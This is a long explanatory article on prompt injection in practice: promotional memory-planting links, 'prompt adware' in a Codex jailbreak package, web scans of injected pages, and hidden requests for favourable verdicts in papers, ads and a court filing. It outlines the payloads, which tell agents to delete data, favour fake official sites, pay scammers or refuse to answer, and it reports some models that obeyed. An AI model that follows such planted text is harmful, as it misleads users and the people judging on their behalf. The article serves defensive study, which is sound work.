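The article illustrated that step with a hypothetical story about a chief financial officer who asks an assistant to compare suppliers of cloud computing. The assistant strongly recommends Relecloud, a fictional company, and the officer commits millions to a contract, having forgotten clicking a summary button weeks earlier. The article then said "This isn't a thought experiment", which could give the impression that the purchase happened, but the sentence refers to real attempts to plant recommendations.

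The article's other examples are hypothetical too. In one, a small business loses its reserves after an assistant recommends cryptocurrency, and in another, a parent receives incomplete advice about an online game. Microsoft also points out that many of the promoted sites have comment sections or forums. An assistant that has saved such a site as authoritative might give extra weight to whatever strangers post there, so the company that planted the entry could be helping them mislead its own customers.

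### What the study did not measure

The 50 prompts are evidence of attempts. Microsoft found that their effect varied between assistants and changed over time, and in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour that people had reported earlier. It gave no success rates and identified no user who received a biased recommendation or bought anything because of one. The OECD nevertheless classes the case as an incident in its database, on the grounds that the harm is real because Microsoft tracked actual attempts, although attempts alone don't show that harm occurred.

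Greshake and colleagues had already shown in 2023 that an injection could persist in the memory of a mock application. More recent research suggests that planted text often fails to reach later tasks. *MemoryDojo* (2026) tested five memory systems of the kind that developers build into agents. Even unoptimised planted text affected all five, but the highest scores on the paper's two measures of reach were 45.7% and 21.0%. On the second measure, the text was more successful in the task that introduced it than in later tasks in every system. The ranking of the systems also changed with the model, which fits Microsoft's finding that results depended on the assistant.

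A promotional injection can even hurt the company behind it. In *The Injection Paradox* (2026), researchers asked seven models to recommend wireless earbuds on the basis of 40 documents, one of which contained a promotional injection. The injection reduced the promoted brand's recommendation rate by 46 percentage points with Claude Opus and by 18 with Claude Sonnet. In a further comparison, the brand's recommendation rate was 28% when the researchers removed the document and zero when they left it in with the injection. The injection was in a retrieved document, where a model trained to resist injection has good reason to discount such text. A promotional sentence in the user's own message or memory might not have the same effect.

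A biased recommendation that reached a user could well be effective. *First Impressions* (2026) found that AI summaries influenced even people who had marked them as unhelpful. The summary was the more influential source about twice as often as participants ranked it as such. Participants were already sceptical of AI, so warning them to be sceptical might not have helped. The study did not involve planted text, but it suggests that asking customers whether an assistant influenced their purchase would measure the harm poorly.

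The comparison suggested earlier for the kettle page would work better, using two test accounts that differ only in the promotional entry. Measuring the entry's effect on purchases would require real shoppers.

### Where marketing ends

The marketer Metehan Yesilyurt proposed the buttons on 29 June 2025, when websites were losing visitors from Google. In *Why "AI Share Buttons" Might Be the Smartest Growth Hack*, Yesilyurt (2025) described the method as "SEO for AI memory", referring to search engine optimisation, the work of making pages rank higher in search results. He compared the buttons to those that share an article on social media, and the resulting audience to an email list. He also suggested that shops run a campaign before Black Friday, so that customers' assistants would already have the brand in memory when the customers started asking what to buy.

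Casey Markee, a consultant to food and lifestyle bloggers, gives the fullest defence of the buttons in Search Engine Land's *AI buttons*, published in April 2026. He argues that most buttons are closer to bookmarks than to prompt injection, because the user sees the prompt and can edit, send or ignore it. He adds that anything the assistant saves affects only that user, whereas older SEO tricks changed search results for everyone. Markee accepts that hidden instructions are deceptive and says that bloggers should avoid them.

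He also has evidence that readers find the buttons useful. On Leite's Culinaria, a well-known food blog, readers clicked 5,416 times for ingredient substitutions, 1,640 times to scale a recipe, 1,531 times for dietary changes and 745 times for a summary (about 8% of these clicks). But the figures don't justify telling an assistant to remember the blog as an expert source, because it can suggest a substitute for buttermilk without that memory.

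There is also little evidence that the method benefits websites. Visits to Leite's Culinaria from ChatGPT rose from 232 in one five-month period to 1,835 in the same period a year later. Markee does not attribute the increase to saved memories, and he says there is no evidence that the buttons improve search rankings or citations by AI systems at scale.

Microsoft objects that users do not know what they are agreeing to. It compares the practice to adware, software that gets onto a computer without clear consent and keeps showing ads. Some marketers agree. Virji (2026), in *The Grounding Wars Are Coming*, a column for the marketing trade, treats hidden instructions as "black-hat", the industry's word for tactics that break the rules.

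Markee and Microsoft agree about hidden instructions but describe the buttons differently. Markee describes a prompt that waits for the user to send it, while Microsoft describes links that run automatically when clicked. Both may be right about different assistants. A user who never gets a chance to read the prompt has not consented to it. Even a user who does get the chance may not read past the request for a summary, which is all the button mentioned.

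One prompt that Markee offers as a good example asks for a recipe summary and also tells the assistant to associate the blog with expertise in the subject. Several prompts in Microsoft's study did much the same. Unlike a bookmark, which records only that a reader wants to find a page again, this kind of memory entry records the site's own judgement of its quality. The assistant may later rely on that judgement as if the reader had made it. LLMrefs' *CiteMET grows your LLM traffic with AI share URL buttons*, a vendor's page that promotes Yesilyurt's method, says visitors from AI answers are likely to buy "because users already trust the recommendation". That trust is valuable to sellers because people expect the assistant to be independent of them.

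If a button labelled "Save this site to my assistant's memory" did only that, it would be ordinary marketing rather than prompt injection, because the user intended the result. A button that offers a summary but also saves an endorsement of the site to the assistant's memory is manipulation, even if the endorsement is mild and deserved.

### Prompt adware

A later case resembles adware more closely because the user installs something. *Prompt Adware*, published by the security company Check Point on 3 November 2026, introduced the term for software that changes an AI agent's standing instructions for commercial ends. Its example was Haiou, a free package for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. People installed Haiou to remove Codex's restrictions, but it also altered the instructions Codex reads in every session. When a user typed a greeting such as "hello", Codex replied with an advertisement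 for an AI gateway, a service that passes requests between an application and a model's provider.

Check Point thinks the developer gave the package away to attract customers to the paid gateway. OpenAI does not officially offer Codex in mainland China, so people there may want an intermediary. According to The Hacker News' *Researchers Uncover Prompt Adware Hidden in OpenAI Codex Jailbreak Toolkit* (2026), the package had been on the code-sharing site GitHub since 10 July 2026. By early November, users had starred it 403 times and copied it 77 times, though neither number counts installations. Another Codex configuration tool included the package, so some people may have received it without looking for it.

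Check Point found little harm. Drimel (2026), in *Hidden AI instructions could create a new enterprise security risk*, writes that the company did not see Haiou steal any data and does not know the gateway to be malicious. He is more concerned that the same mechanism could influence recommendations or technical advice without the user noticing. A programmer who says hello and gets an advertisement knows that something is wrong, but may not notice a biased answer about which database to use. Check Point sells security products, and Drimel presents this hidden influence as a possibility rather than something the company observed.

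Prompt adware meets the literal definition of prompt injection, since the user did not intend Codex to advertise anything. It stretches the definition because Codex did not mistake outside material for an instruction; it correctly followed the file where it looks for its user's instructions, and that file contained the advertisement. The failure came earlier, when the user let an untrusted program edit the file. An ordinary program with the same access could have changed other settings or displayed the advertisement itself.

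The main remedy is therefore to check software before installing it and to look at what it has changed afterwards. Training a model to ignore instructions in web pages would not help, but the model can still make a difference. Haiou's developer had also experimented with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and in Check Point's tests Claude Code recognised the attempted injection and declined to follow it.

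### Reviewing and deleting memories

Most assistants let users see their saved memories. Microsoft advises people to look through the list, delete any entries they do not recognise, and clear the memory from time to time if they have clicked on doubtful links. Reviewing the list reduces n in the formula above. If the user found the promotional entry after five relevant questions instead of 20, the average would fall from 0.6 to 0.15 altered answers per click.

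Deleting saved memories may not fully remove a planted entry. In ChatGPT, users can delete individual saved items, turn memory off or use temporary chats that leave nothing behind, according to Notebookcheck. But ChatGPT also learns from past conversations, and OpenAI warns that the newer memory summary does not necessarily include every detail ChatGPT can draw on. The "Don't mention this again" option makes ChatGPT refer to something less often but does not delete its source. Past chats also remain after a user deletes everything in the summary and turns memory off. To remove a planted entry, a user should therefore also delete the conversation that introduced it, then ask a relevant question in a new chat to see whether ChatGPT still mentions the company.

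Recognising the entry may be the harder part, because a sentence naming a budgeting website as a good source on personal finance looks like something the user might have said. Users could judge an entry more easily if the assistant recorded where it came from, such as a link they opened on a certain day. ChatGPT has a partial version of this, sometimes listing the saved memories, past chats or files it used for an answer below that answer.

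Many users will not look. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References in LLM-powered Conversational AI* (2026), a user study of several assistants, people hovered over or clicked on references less than 25% of the time with every assistant. Rates were highest with ChatGPT, at about 22% for hovering and 12% for clicking. Satisfaction still remained high. Microsoft also suggests asking the assistant why it made a suspicious recommendation, but this helps only people who are already suspicious, and the assistant may give plausible reasons that don't mention the memory.

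Assistants could reduce the risk by saving less. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026), a study of attacks on agents' memory, found that frequent saving and recall improve an agent's performance on long tasks but also expose it to more planted text. It also found that existing defences against prompt injection only partly cover memory. Turning memory off removes the risk, but also the convenience. Assistants could instead save facts about the user automatically, such as a diet or a job, and require confirmation before saving a judgement about a company or product.

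### Monitoring links

Companies can look for the links as well as the memories. Microsoft published searches its security customers can run on emails and Teams messages to find links that open an AI assistant with a prompt about remembering or trusting a source. Another search shows which employees clicked these links. The searches can go back up to 30 days.

Searching for these links is easier than searching for injections in general, because the prompt is in the link and the company can read it before anyone clicks. But the searches rely on a short list of English words, so they will miss a prompt that uses different ones. They will also flag a harmless prompt that asks an assistant to cite its sources, so someone still has to read the results.

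Searches of email and Teams also miss buttons on websites, where most readers would find them. Microsoft says that companies can search browsing records in the same way, though these would not normally cover an employee's own phone. A click does not prove that the assistant saved anything, so the company would have to ask the employee to check, and to delete any entry before using the assistant to choose a supplier.

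## Web pages that address AI readers

A promotional link reaches an assistant's memory only if somebody clicks it, but any assistant that reads a web page may pick up instructions for AI systems that the site's owner has written into it. Several groups searched the web for such instructions in 2026 and found thousands of examples. Many are meant to make an AI system produce nonsense, stop reading or praise the site. Nearly all of this evidence shows only attempts.

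### What the scans counted

In April 2026, Google published the results of a search for prompt injections in Common Crawl, a public web archive that takes monthly snapshots of 2 to 3 billion pages each. Software first looked for phrases common in injections. Google's Gemini model then judged what each suspicious passage was for and whether it fitted the page around it, and people reviewed the results.

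The last two stages were necessary because most of the phrases turned up in articles about prompt injection, and a security blog that quotes an injection contains the same words as a page that uses one. Sewani describes the same difficulty in *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, an April 2026 report for Forcepoint.

Most of what remained fell into six groups: pranks, guidance for AI summaries, search promotion, and attempts to deter AI agents, steal data or destroy files. The guidance came from site owners who wanted summaries of their pages to include relevant context, and Google considered it benign. Google found only a few attempts to steal data. It thought most of the destructive text came from individual site owners who were experimenting or joking.

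The malicious category grew by 32% between the November 2025 and February 2026 snapshots. Google did not publish the number of cases in either month, so the increase could be from 25 pages to 33 or from 2,500 to 3,300. Google applies the label "malicious" only to theft and destruction, so the figure probably excludes promotion and deterrence. It is unclear whether Google adjusted for differences in size between the snapshots. Common Crawl skips sites that require a login or forbid crawling, so the archive omits most social media, which Google is reserving for a separate study.

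Khodayari and colleagues provide the kind of count that Google left out. Their scan of 1.2 billion addresses, the one Damianakis and Psounis cite, covered about half of Common Crawl's October 2025 archive. They searched for 3,963 phrases, got 27,860 matches and confirmed 12,075 of them as injections, on 9,676 pages and 285 hosts (a host is roughly one website). That is about one page in 124,000 and one host in 87,000. Both rates are minimums, since the search could miss injections in other languages, in images or in unfamiliar wording.

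Site operators placed 81% of these injections. Another 18% were in material that other people published on a platform, such as job advertisements, and 2% were in users' comments.

Repeating one instruction across a site can add hundreds of injections to such a count. One host had 540 pages with the same instruction to treat the page as the authority on its subject. Khodayari and colleagues found more examples through two search services for internet-connected servers, bringing their total to 15,387 injections on 2,042 hosts. Half of those hosts used the same template, a request to repeat a fixed piece of text forever. The larger collection is useful for studying what people ask for, but the share of each kind of request depends partly on where the researchers looked.

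Andrews (2026), in *Prompt injection in HTTP headers*, searched 217 million web responses for messages in their headers, the technical information a server sends ahead of a page. She found 7,959 sites addressing AI agents there, but only 30 injection attempts. In a follow-up on llms.txt, a file that some sites publish for AI systems, she found injection attempts on two of 113,457 sites. Khodayari and colleagues counted 5,408 header injections in their part of Common Crawl. They searched more responses and counted a site's header again for each page that carried it, which probably explains much of the difference.

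Andrews' figures also show that most messages to AI systems are not injections. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, opens its report by asking AI agents to treat the malicious examples on the page as educational and not to follow them. An assistant's operator would want the assistant to do this even without the request.

Unit 42's March 2026 report is based on the company's own monitoring data and gives percentages but no totals. The most common aim was to produce irrelevant output (28.6%), followed by destroying data (14.2%). Getting harmful content past AI moderators is third in the report's text, at 9.5%, but the description of the chart gives 5.5%. The higher figure is more likely to be right, because the chart's slices add up to 99.5% with it and only 95.5% with the lower one.

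The report also found that 37.8% of the placements were in plain view, whereas Khodayari and colleagues classed about 87% of the injections they found as hidden from people. The two groups collected their pages differently, so each figure could be right for its own collection. The 87% also includes everything in headers, which browsers never display, and the academic test for hidden text also covered text that is merely hard to read. Someone who reads only the assistant's summary will not see the injected text even when the page displays it.

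### Nonsense, endless pages and refusals

Khodayari and colleagues also found that the most common aim was to make the assistant produce nonsense, accounting for 8,469 of the 15,387 injections in their larger collection. Typical injections request random numbers, an unrelated story or a recipe. If an assistant obeys, a user who wanted a summary gets a useless answer, but can at least see that it is useless. Unit 42 rates this aim as low severity and describes the motive as playful, protective or non-malicious.

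Sewani describes a page whose footer told AI summarisers to credit the author by name, mention that he was available for consulting, and scatter an irrelevant word through the summary. The irrelevant word could make a reader distrust the whole summary, including the accurate parts. It could also undermine the advertisement by exposing it.

Some pages are written to waste an AI system's resources. One personal blog contained an instruction to print a single word millions of times. Google found a page designed to lure AI readers to a second page whose text never finishes loading, perhaps to use up their computing time or make them stop with an error. Both tactics resemble Greshake and colleagues' test on Bing Chat, in which a long background job made the assistant time out.

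Other pages are designed to make the assistant refuse to answer. One in Sewani's report falsely states that a copyright owner has forbidden AI systems to answer questions about the page. Another imitates an internal safety signal to trigger a standard refusal. Like the planted document that stopped Copilot from discussing jacket sales, these pages exploit caution that the model's developer deliberately built in. Sewani suggests that someone could use the method to silence an AI moderator or a competitor's research tool.

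A user who asked for a summary of that page alone can still open it. The user loses more when an assistant reads several pages to answer one question, because one page could block the entire answer, much as one malicious email could block the summary of an inbox. None of the scans tested this multi-page case.

The destructive text tells an agent to delete files or a database. Unit 42 rates it as critical because it would cause the worst outage if an agent with the necessary access obeyed. The rating reflects how bad a successful attack would be, not how likely it is. Google considered the simple example it found unlikely to work.

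### What an output limit saves

Model providers generally charge by the token, with one price for text the model reads and a higher price for text it writes. The monthly cost of reading one page is therefore:

cost = N × (tokens read × input price + tokens written × output price)

N is the number of times the service reads the page. An output cap limits the tokens written in each reading, and therefore the loss from that reading, even if the page contains instructions to write more.

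Suppose a shopping service reads a 5,000-token page 10,000 times a month, and the model costs $2 per million tokens read and $10 per million tokens written. The page contains an instruction to write a five-million-token reply, and we assume for now that the model always obeys. All these numbers are invented.

| Invented case | Tokens written per request | Cost per request | Cost per month |
|---|---|---|---|
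| Ordinary summary | 300 | $0.013 | $130 |
| Page obeyed, no cap | 5,000,000 | $50.01 | $500,100 |
| Page obeyed, cap of 4,000 tokens | 4,000 | $0.05 | $500 |
| Same cap, with two retries | 12,000 | $0.15 | $1,500 |

The cap reduces the maximum cost of one reading from about $50 to five cents, but repeated readings multiply that cost. The last row shows a common cause of repetition, in which the software detects that the summary is unusable and tries again, and the page spoils each new attempt.

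If the model follows the page's instructions only 2% of the time and its reply length is capped, the page adds $7.40 a month to the ordinary bill, or $27.40 with retries. Without a cap, it would add about $10,000. This last figure is theoretical because models have a built-in maximum reply length, but that maximum is usually far longer than a summary needs.

A cap on output length protects the operator's money more than the user's answer, because the user still receives 4,000 tokens of nonsense, or an error message, instead of a summary. The cap can also cut off a long answer that the user wanted, so a service that writes reports needs a higher limit than one that writes summaries. The limit has to include any reasoning the model does before it answers, because the operator pays for that too.

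An endless page wastes resources while the service reads it, so an output cap does not help. The service needs a maximum download size and a time limit, like the time limit that would have saved MathGPT. To avoid reading the same page repeatedly, the service can store a summary and reuse it until the page changes, or stop visiting the page after several failed attempts. The second option lets a page's author stop the service from visiting, which may be what the author wanted.

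Planted text tends to stay on a page, so an assistant that revisits the page will probably read it again. Khodayari and colleagues checked older copies of the pages in the Internet Archive. Of the pages with a copy from a year earlier, 66% already had an injection in that copy, as did 93% of those with a copy from three months earlier.

A long page can also cause a model to fail, even if the model ignores every instruction on it. Khodayari and colleagues asked 13 models to summarize the same 100 pages in four formats. None of the pages had been lengthened as an attack. When the models received only the plain text, 0.7% of the runs ended in an error. When they received the server's full response, including all the code, 25.8% did, because the material was too long for some models' context windows.

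Plain text is therefore cheaper and more reliable to process, but it also made the models more likely to follow the injection, which they did in 3.9% of the plain-text runs and 0.2% of the full-response runs. The researchers attribute this partly to the page's code, which shows that a passage was hidden, and partly to errors in the full-response runs, since a model that fails to produce a summary cannot follow the injection either. Converting the page to plain text removes the code but keeps the hidden passage. Removing the invisible text itself, as Figueroa advised for email, would avoid this problem.

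### Promotion and false official sites

Pages written to change what an assistant tells its user are less common than pages written to make it produce nonsense. About a tenth of the injections in Khodayari and colleagues' larger collection, roughly 1,500, were designed to influence reputations. Of these, 1,040 were meant to promote a page or product, 542 to make the model cite a source, and 502 to obtain a positive review. Some had more than one goal.

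The number of hosts varies widely between these groups. The 502 requests for positive reviews came from 85 hosts, which means many separate owners had the idea. All 542 demands for citation came from two hosts.

Much of this promotion is crude. Unit 42 describes a spa whose website instructed AI systems to write only a favourable review and to claim advantages over its competitors. Another page, in Sewani's collection, instructed them to send users to its site and then to stop reading. Google also found a more intricate promotional text that seemed to come from an automated marketing tool. Free tools are similarly used to create the links that save endorsements in assistants' memory. If such tools spread, a site could carry an injection that its owner has never read.

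Promotional injections on web pages can backfire, as the one in the wireless-earbud experiment did. The commercial models in Khodayari and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.4 and ByteDance's Seed 2.0 Mini, pointed out the injection in 25% of their runs. A spa is worse off when a summary of its page warns about hidden instructions than it would be without the instructions.

Fraudulent sites have less to lose because they have no reputation to protect. Unit 42 found a site that impersonated a well-known betting company and claimed, in visible text at the foot of the page, to be the company's only official site. An assistant that accepted this claim could send a user who asked for the company's web address to the fraudulent site.

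The security company Zscaler tested a similar case on 26 models in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, which Infosecurity Magazine covered under the same title in July 2026. The site imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings. Hidden text told AI systems to treat the fake site as the official one and rank it first for searches such as how to log in. Zscaler asked an agent to decide which addresses were trustworthy.

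Two of the 26 models accepted the fake DeBank site. GPT-5.4 did so only when the agent had the fake site and other sources but not the real site, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 only when the agent had nothing but the fake site. No model was fooled when the agent also had the real site to compare.

Zscaler calls this "measurable real-world impact", but the result comes from the company's own test environment. The post does not report how many times the agent ran each test, so two failures in 26 is a rough result. It also does not describe a test without the hidden instruction, like the one suggested for the kettle page. The site's other false information, including data that named the real company as its publisher, might have been enough to mislead the two models.

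Despite these doubts, giving a model an independent reference for judging a site is still useful. The site's claims about itself are weak evidence, and such a reference helped in Zscaler's test. An assistant for bank customers, for example, could check any link against a list of official addresses before showing it to a user. That would protect against false claims as well as injected instructions.

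### Site owners who want AI systems to leave

A large share of the planted text comes from people trying to protect their own work. Khodayari and colleagues collected about 4,000 data-protection injections, divided almost equally between personal information and copyright. These injections mainly targeted crawlers and scrapers, which are programs that collect web pages in bulk. So did the injections meant to identify AI bots and much of the nonsense text.

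The owners have a reasonable complaint. For decades, websites have used a file called robots.txt to list pages that automated visitors should not access, but compliance is voluntary, and Khodayari and colleagues cite research showing that AI agents do not consistently respect it. An owner whose robots.txt file has been ignored may feel entitled to write text that AI agents cannot so easily ignore. The text is on the owner's own page, is easy to add and does not bother human readers.

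Owners of forms and forums also use injections to detect text written by AI. An employer, for example, may add an instruction to a job advertisement telling any AI system to include a particular phrase in the application. About 2,500 of the injections are tests of this kind. They do not affect applicants who write their own applications, but may expose those who use an assistant without reading the result, as intended. The injection still alters the assistant's answer to suit someone other than the applicant, but it is hard to see this as wronging the applicant if the employer had asked for applications written without AI.

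Whether such text counts as prompt injection depends on what the assistant's operator intended. If the operator has chosen to honour sites' wishes, an assistant that leaves when a page asks it to is working as intended. The same request is an injection if the operator meant the assistant to read the page regardless. A site owner who wants AI systems to respect the request could reasonably object that this lets the operator alone decide what counts as an injection.

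Injected text is harder to justify as a deterrent when it is meant to cause damage. Khodayari and colleagues found that 53% of injections were meant to corrupt the processing of a page instead of stating a clear rule about access. They describe the practice as a source of friction more than a means of control. Some texts combine a copyright notice with a demand for random output, which makes their "offensive" and "defensive" categories hard to separate. A well-behaved agent can't learn from the demand for random output what the owner would permit.

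An instruction aimed at bulk collectors can also affect other visitors. A company building a training collection may simply save millions of pages, and no model acts on the instruction while the pages are being saved. An assistant asked to summarise one article reads the page immediately, so it is more exposed to the instruction than the collector is. The person using that assistant may be a paying subscriber, or may rely on it because of poor eyesight.

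Unit 42's ratings partly reflect this difference. It rates text that keeps bots away from proprietary content as benign and low severity, but text that makes an AI assistant refuse to process a page as medium. A page owner may not be able to write text that affects only bots or only assistants.

Injected text is also an unreliable deterrent. In the summary tests, the two commercial models followed the injected instructions in only five of 800 runs. Small models followed them in 4.2% of runs, so the text mainly deters people who use the cheapest systems. Blocking unwanted visitors at the server or requiring a login does not depend on a model following instructions, but it takes more work and can also shut out human readers.

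Khodayari and colleagues question whether robots.txt is sufficient and argue for a standard, enforceable way for sites to state how AI systems may use their pages. Unlike an injected request for random numbers, such a standard could distinguish between training a model on an article and summarising it for one reader. It would help only if operators followed it, and some site owners turned to injection because operators did not consistently follow robots.txt.

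### Why planted text is not a count of victims

At least one crawler has fetched every page in an archive, but a language model may never have read it. Khodayari and colleagues found lower rates of injection among the 10,000 most popular domains, with exceptions that included some popular job and shopping sites, and a concentration among domains ranked between 100,000th and one millionth. Planted text is generally more common on sites that fewer people visit, and presumably fewer people send their assistants there.

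Most models that read the injected text ignore it. Across all 5,200 runs in the summary tests, the models followed the injection 81 times, or 1.6%. Each model received the page directly, so a failed search cannot explain the low rate. The tests covered only summaries, and an agent on a longer task might be more or less vulnerable. A model that follows an injection may also do no harm, for example if the instruction is to adopt a silly tone.

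The number of injected pages is a poor guide to the number of victims, because it can be far too high or far too low. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a search finds 10,000 injected pages and that assistants read 1% of them 50 times each in a month. If assistants obey the injection in 1.6% of those 5,000 readings, they obey it 80 times. If 60 of those 80 cases produce obvious nonsense, 20 people might receive an altered answer they could believe. But if assistants read a single injected page a million times, they would obey it 16,000 times at the same rate.

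The reports also overlap, so their totals cannot be added together. Unit 42 and Sewani both list the same site, which tries to make agents send money. A page selling running shoes, which Unit 42 reported in March, is also on Zscaler's list of sites connected with a payment scam. Unit 42's examples include the blog that asked for a word to be printed millions of times, and Khodayari and colleagues' collection contains the same request.

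Payments to a scammer don't prove that an AI system was deceived either. In the payment scam, a fake documentation page told AI agents to buy a three-dollar licence key, and four of the 26 models in Zscaler's test paid with pretend money. The scammer's real cryptocurrency account had received money, but in larger amounts than the page asked for. Zscaler infers that the account may have been used in earlier attacks. The page also made the same false offer to human developers, so even a three-dollar payment would not have shown that the victim was an AI system.

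Shared wording is also ambiguous, since it could come from organised tools or from site owners copying a well-known joke from one another. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* notes that neither Google nor Forcepoint found evidence of sophisticated, coordinated campaigns, although Forcepoint took repeated templates as a sign of organised tools. In Khodayari and colleagues' collection, 54 templates accounted for 95% of the injections.

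The scans may equally have missed people who were harmed. A site can show an injection only to AI agents and an ordinary page to everyone else, including the crawler that feeds the archive. The companies that run assistants are better placed to count victims, because they can search their own records for cases where an assistant followed a page's instructions against the user's request. None of these reports includes such a count.

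## Automated reviewers told what verdict to give

Anyone who submits a research paper, job application, advertisement or court filing has an obvious reason to plant instructions in it if the person judging it uses AI to read it. In these cases, the planted instructions alter a verdict, such as a reviewer's score or the approval of an advertisement. A false verdict misleads whoever relied on the AI, but it often does the most harm to someone else, such as a competing researcher, another applicant, a shopper or the other side in a lawsuit.

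An assistant may never come across a planted web page, but a reviewer has to read the paper they agreed to review. If they give the paper to a model, the model receives the hidden text as well. Academic publishing rules often forbid reviewers from doing this, and some authors have cited those rules to defend their hidden text.

### Requests for praise in research papers

Journals and conferences ask other researchers to review a paper before they accept it. Many computer scientists also post their papers before review, as preprints, on the public server arXiv. In 2025, reporters from Nikkei Asia found 17 arXiv preprints that contained hidden instructions for AI systems to praise the paper, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Some Researchers Are Hiding Secret Messages in Their Papers*. The preprints came from 14 institutions in eight countries, including Japan, South Korea and China (AI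 Incident Database, *Report 5475*, 2025).

Lin (2025), in *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, searched for phrases typical of these prompts on 7 July 2025 and found 18 papers containing them. Ten asked only for a positive review, three only for a recommendation to accept the paper, and two for both. The other three supplied an outline of the review, with strengths to stress and trivial weaknesses to mention. Many of the papers used nearly identical wording, which suggests to Lin that authors copied it from one another. *Hey, Neurips and ICML. Time to do some scraping of your submissions*, a post on a statistics blog, traces the idea to a Twitter post and a paper from late 2024, both intended to expose the weakness rather than exploit it.

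Lin found no examples on four other preprint servers or in published papers. But conferences keep most submissions private, and an author could include the text in a submission and remove it before posting the paper. The 18 papers may be just those whose authors forgot to remove it. They are evidence of attempts to influence reviews, but Lin does not identify any paper that a journal or conference accepted because of the text.

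The authors' institutions reacted differently. According to The Decoder, a professor at KAIST in South Korea called the practice unacceptable and announced the withdrawal of one paper, while Waseda University in Japan defended the practice as a response to reviewers who use AI.

The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) learned of the problem after it had chosen its papers for 2025. Its organisers then looked for hidden requests and found a handful among the accepted papers. According to ICML's *Publication Ethics*, they let the papers stand because the conference was about a week away and the authors had probably booked their travel, but they reported the authors to the conference's board. For 2026, ICML's *Peer-review Ethics* sets a harsher rule, which allows the organisers to reject all of an author's submitted papers if one contains an injection, even if some of its authors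 didn't know about it. This could punish an innocent co-author, but it gives everyone named on a paper a reason to check the file.

### How far the text moves a score

*When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025) measured how a short hidden request for a positive review with no negatives affected AI reviews of 1,441 papers. The request raised the average rating from roughly 6.86 to 7.21, but the strengths and weaknesses that the reviews discussed hardly changed.

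*Publish to Perish* (2025) tested GPT-4o with a hidden request found in real preprints, repeating the test five times. The model ignored the instruction to leave out negatives. Its reviews were positive, but it also praised the same papers without the hidden text, so the experiment could not show that the injection had any effect.

In most of the research, the effect of an injection is hard to measure because AI reviewers are generous even without one. Keuper (2025), in *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications*, collected 1,000 reviews, written by a wide range of models, of papers from the 2024 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). Simple injections pushed acceptance as high as 100%, but many of the models already recommended acceptance more than 95% of the time, so the injection could add little. *ChatGPT* (2025) tested newer systems,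 ChatGPT-5.1, Grok and Gemini Pro, and reports that ChatGPT and Gemini mostly gave papers with planted text ratings between 6 and 8. Those ratings alone are weak evidence that the planted text worked, since the models might have rated the papers highly without it.

*Beyond Imitation* (2026) used some papers that a conference had rejected, probably because they should leave more room for improvement. The AI reviewers still scored the unaltered versions above the borderline for acceptance. The study suggests that the authors had improved their papers between rejection and posting.

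Lin cites a much larger effect from the December 2024 paper by Rui Ye and colleagues, in which injected text raised the average score from 5.34 to 7.99. The lower starting score left more room for an increase. The text may also have been more persuasive than a one-line request because, like the three outlines in Lin's collection, it included instructions on which strengths to stress and how to play down the weaknesses.

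The other reviewers' scores dilute either effect. If a paper has four reviewers and one submits an unedited AI review, an increase of 0.35 in that review's score raises the paper's average by about 0.09, which would matter only to a paper almost exactly on the borderline. An increase of 2.65 raises the average by about 0.66, enough to change many decisions. But if the model recommends accepting nearly every paper, the author may gain more from the reviewer's decision to use AI than from the hidden text.

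The reviewer's own request also matters. When Lin explicitly asked a model for critical comments, the hidden text did not change its answer.

### Job applications

Hidden instructions can mislead employers who sort applications with AI as well as reviewers who rely on it. Schneier (2025), in *Hiding Prompt Injections in Academic Papers*, calls the hidden requests for praise an obvious extension of instructions in résumés. He traces the practice to early 2023, when Mark Riedl got Bing to describe him as a time travel expert by adding a line to his own web page. Riedl's claim was a joke, but an applicant could plant a believable claim in the same way.

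The evidence that anyone has gained a job this way is weak. Unit 42 at Palo Alto Networks describes the "hire me" prompts seen in real résumés as low-impact or anecdotal. Its collection includes a page with instructions for AI recruiters to rate a candidate as extremely qualified, and it rates such attempts as medium severity because they could distort hiring decisions. The law firm Mintz warned American employers about the risk in *AI Prompt Injections* in July 2026, but its main example came from a court.

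A successful injection would be hard to notice, because the applicants it pushes down the list rarely learn why an employer turned them down and never see the other résumés. The employer could check by removing any hidden text from the applications, ranking them again and comparing the two lists.

### A scam advertisement

In December 2025, Unit 42 reported what it believed was the first real-world attempt to get a scam past an AI system that reviews advertisements. The page advertised "military glasses" with a fake discount and invented customer comments. Hidden text on the page demanded approval and falsely stated that a compliance team had already validated the advertisement. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's emails also paired requests with false authorisations.

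Advertising platforms rely on such checks to keep scams away from shoppers. A shopper sees the advertisement only after the check and cannot know that part of its text was written for the checker. Unit 42 found 24 injection attempts on the page, which suggests that the scammer did not know which, if any, would work. The advertisement is evidence of an attempt, but Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case in which this kind of text had fooled an ad checker in actual use.

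A scammer also loses little by attempting prompt injection, because a check that hadn't been manipulated would reject the advertisement anyway. A researcher who gets caught, however, can lose a paper that might have been accepted on its merits. Penalties that deter researchers are therefore unlikely to deter scammers, so the platform has to depend on its checks.

### Instructions in court filings

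Matthew Elliott represented himself in a lawsuit against the New York Bariatric Group in Connecticut's Superior Court. On 24 July 2026, he filed a motion containing hidden text that instructed any AI system reading it to agree with him and to treat a clerk's earlier ruling against him as an error that needed correcting. Judge Walter Spader Jr. found the text after noticing odd stretches of blank space while reading the filings on paper, according to Harris Beach Murtha's *The First Documented Prompt Injection Attack Aimed at a U.S. Court*.

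On 31 July the judge ordered Elliott to explain himself and warned him about concealing text. Elliott kept hiding text in his later filings, including jokes and a link to a cartoon clip. He submitted some of these filings on the morning of the hearing.

Spader ruled on 6 August. Berman (2026), in *Court Sanction for Plaintiff’s Use of Prompt-Injection*, quotes him as writing that the court does not use AI to review filings, so the text had no effect on any ruling, and that "the wrong lies in the attempt". The judge let the lawsuit continue but withdrew Elliott's permission to file electronically, so Elliott now has to bring paper documents to the clerk's office. This sanction suits the offence because a model reading a scan cannot pick up text that is invisible on paper.

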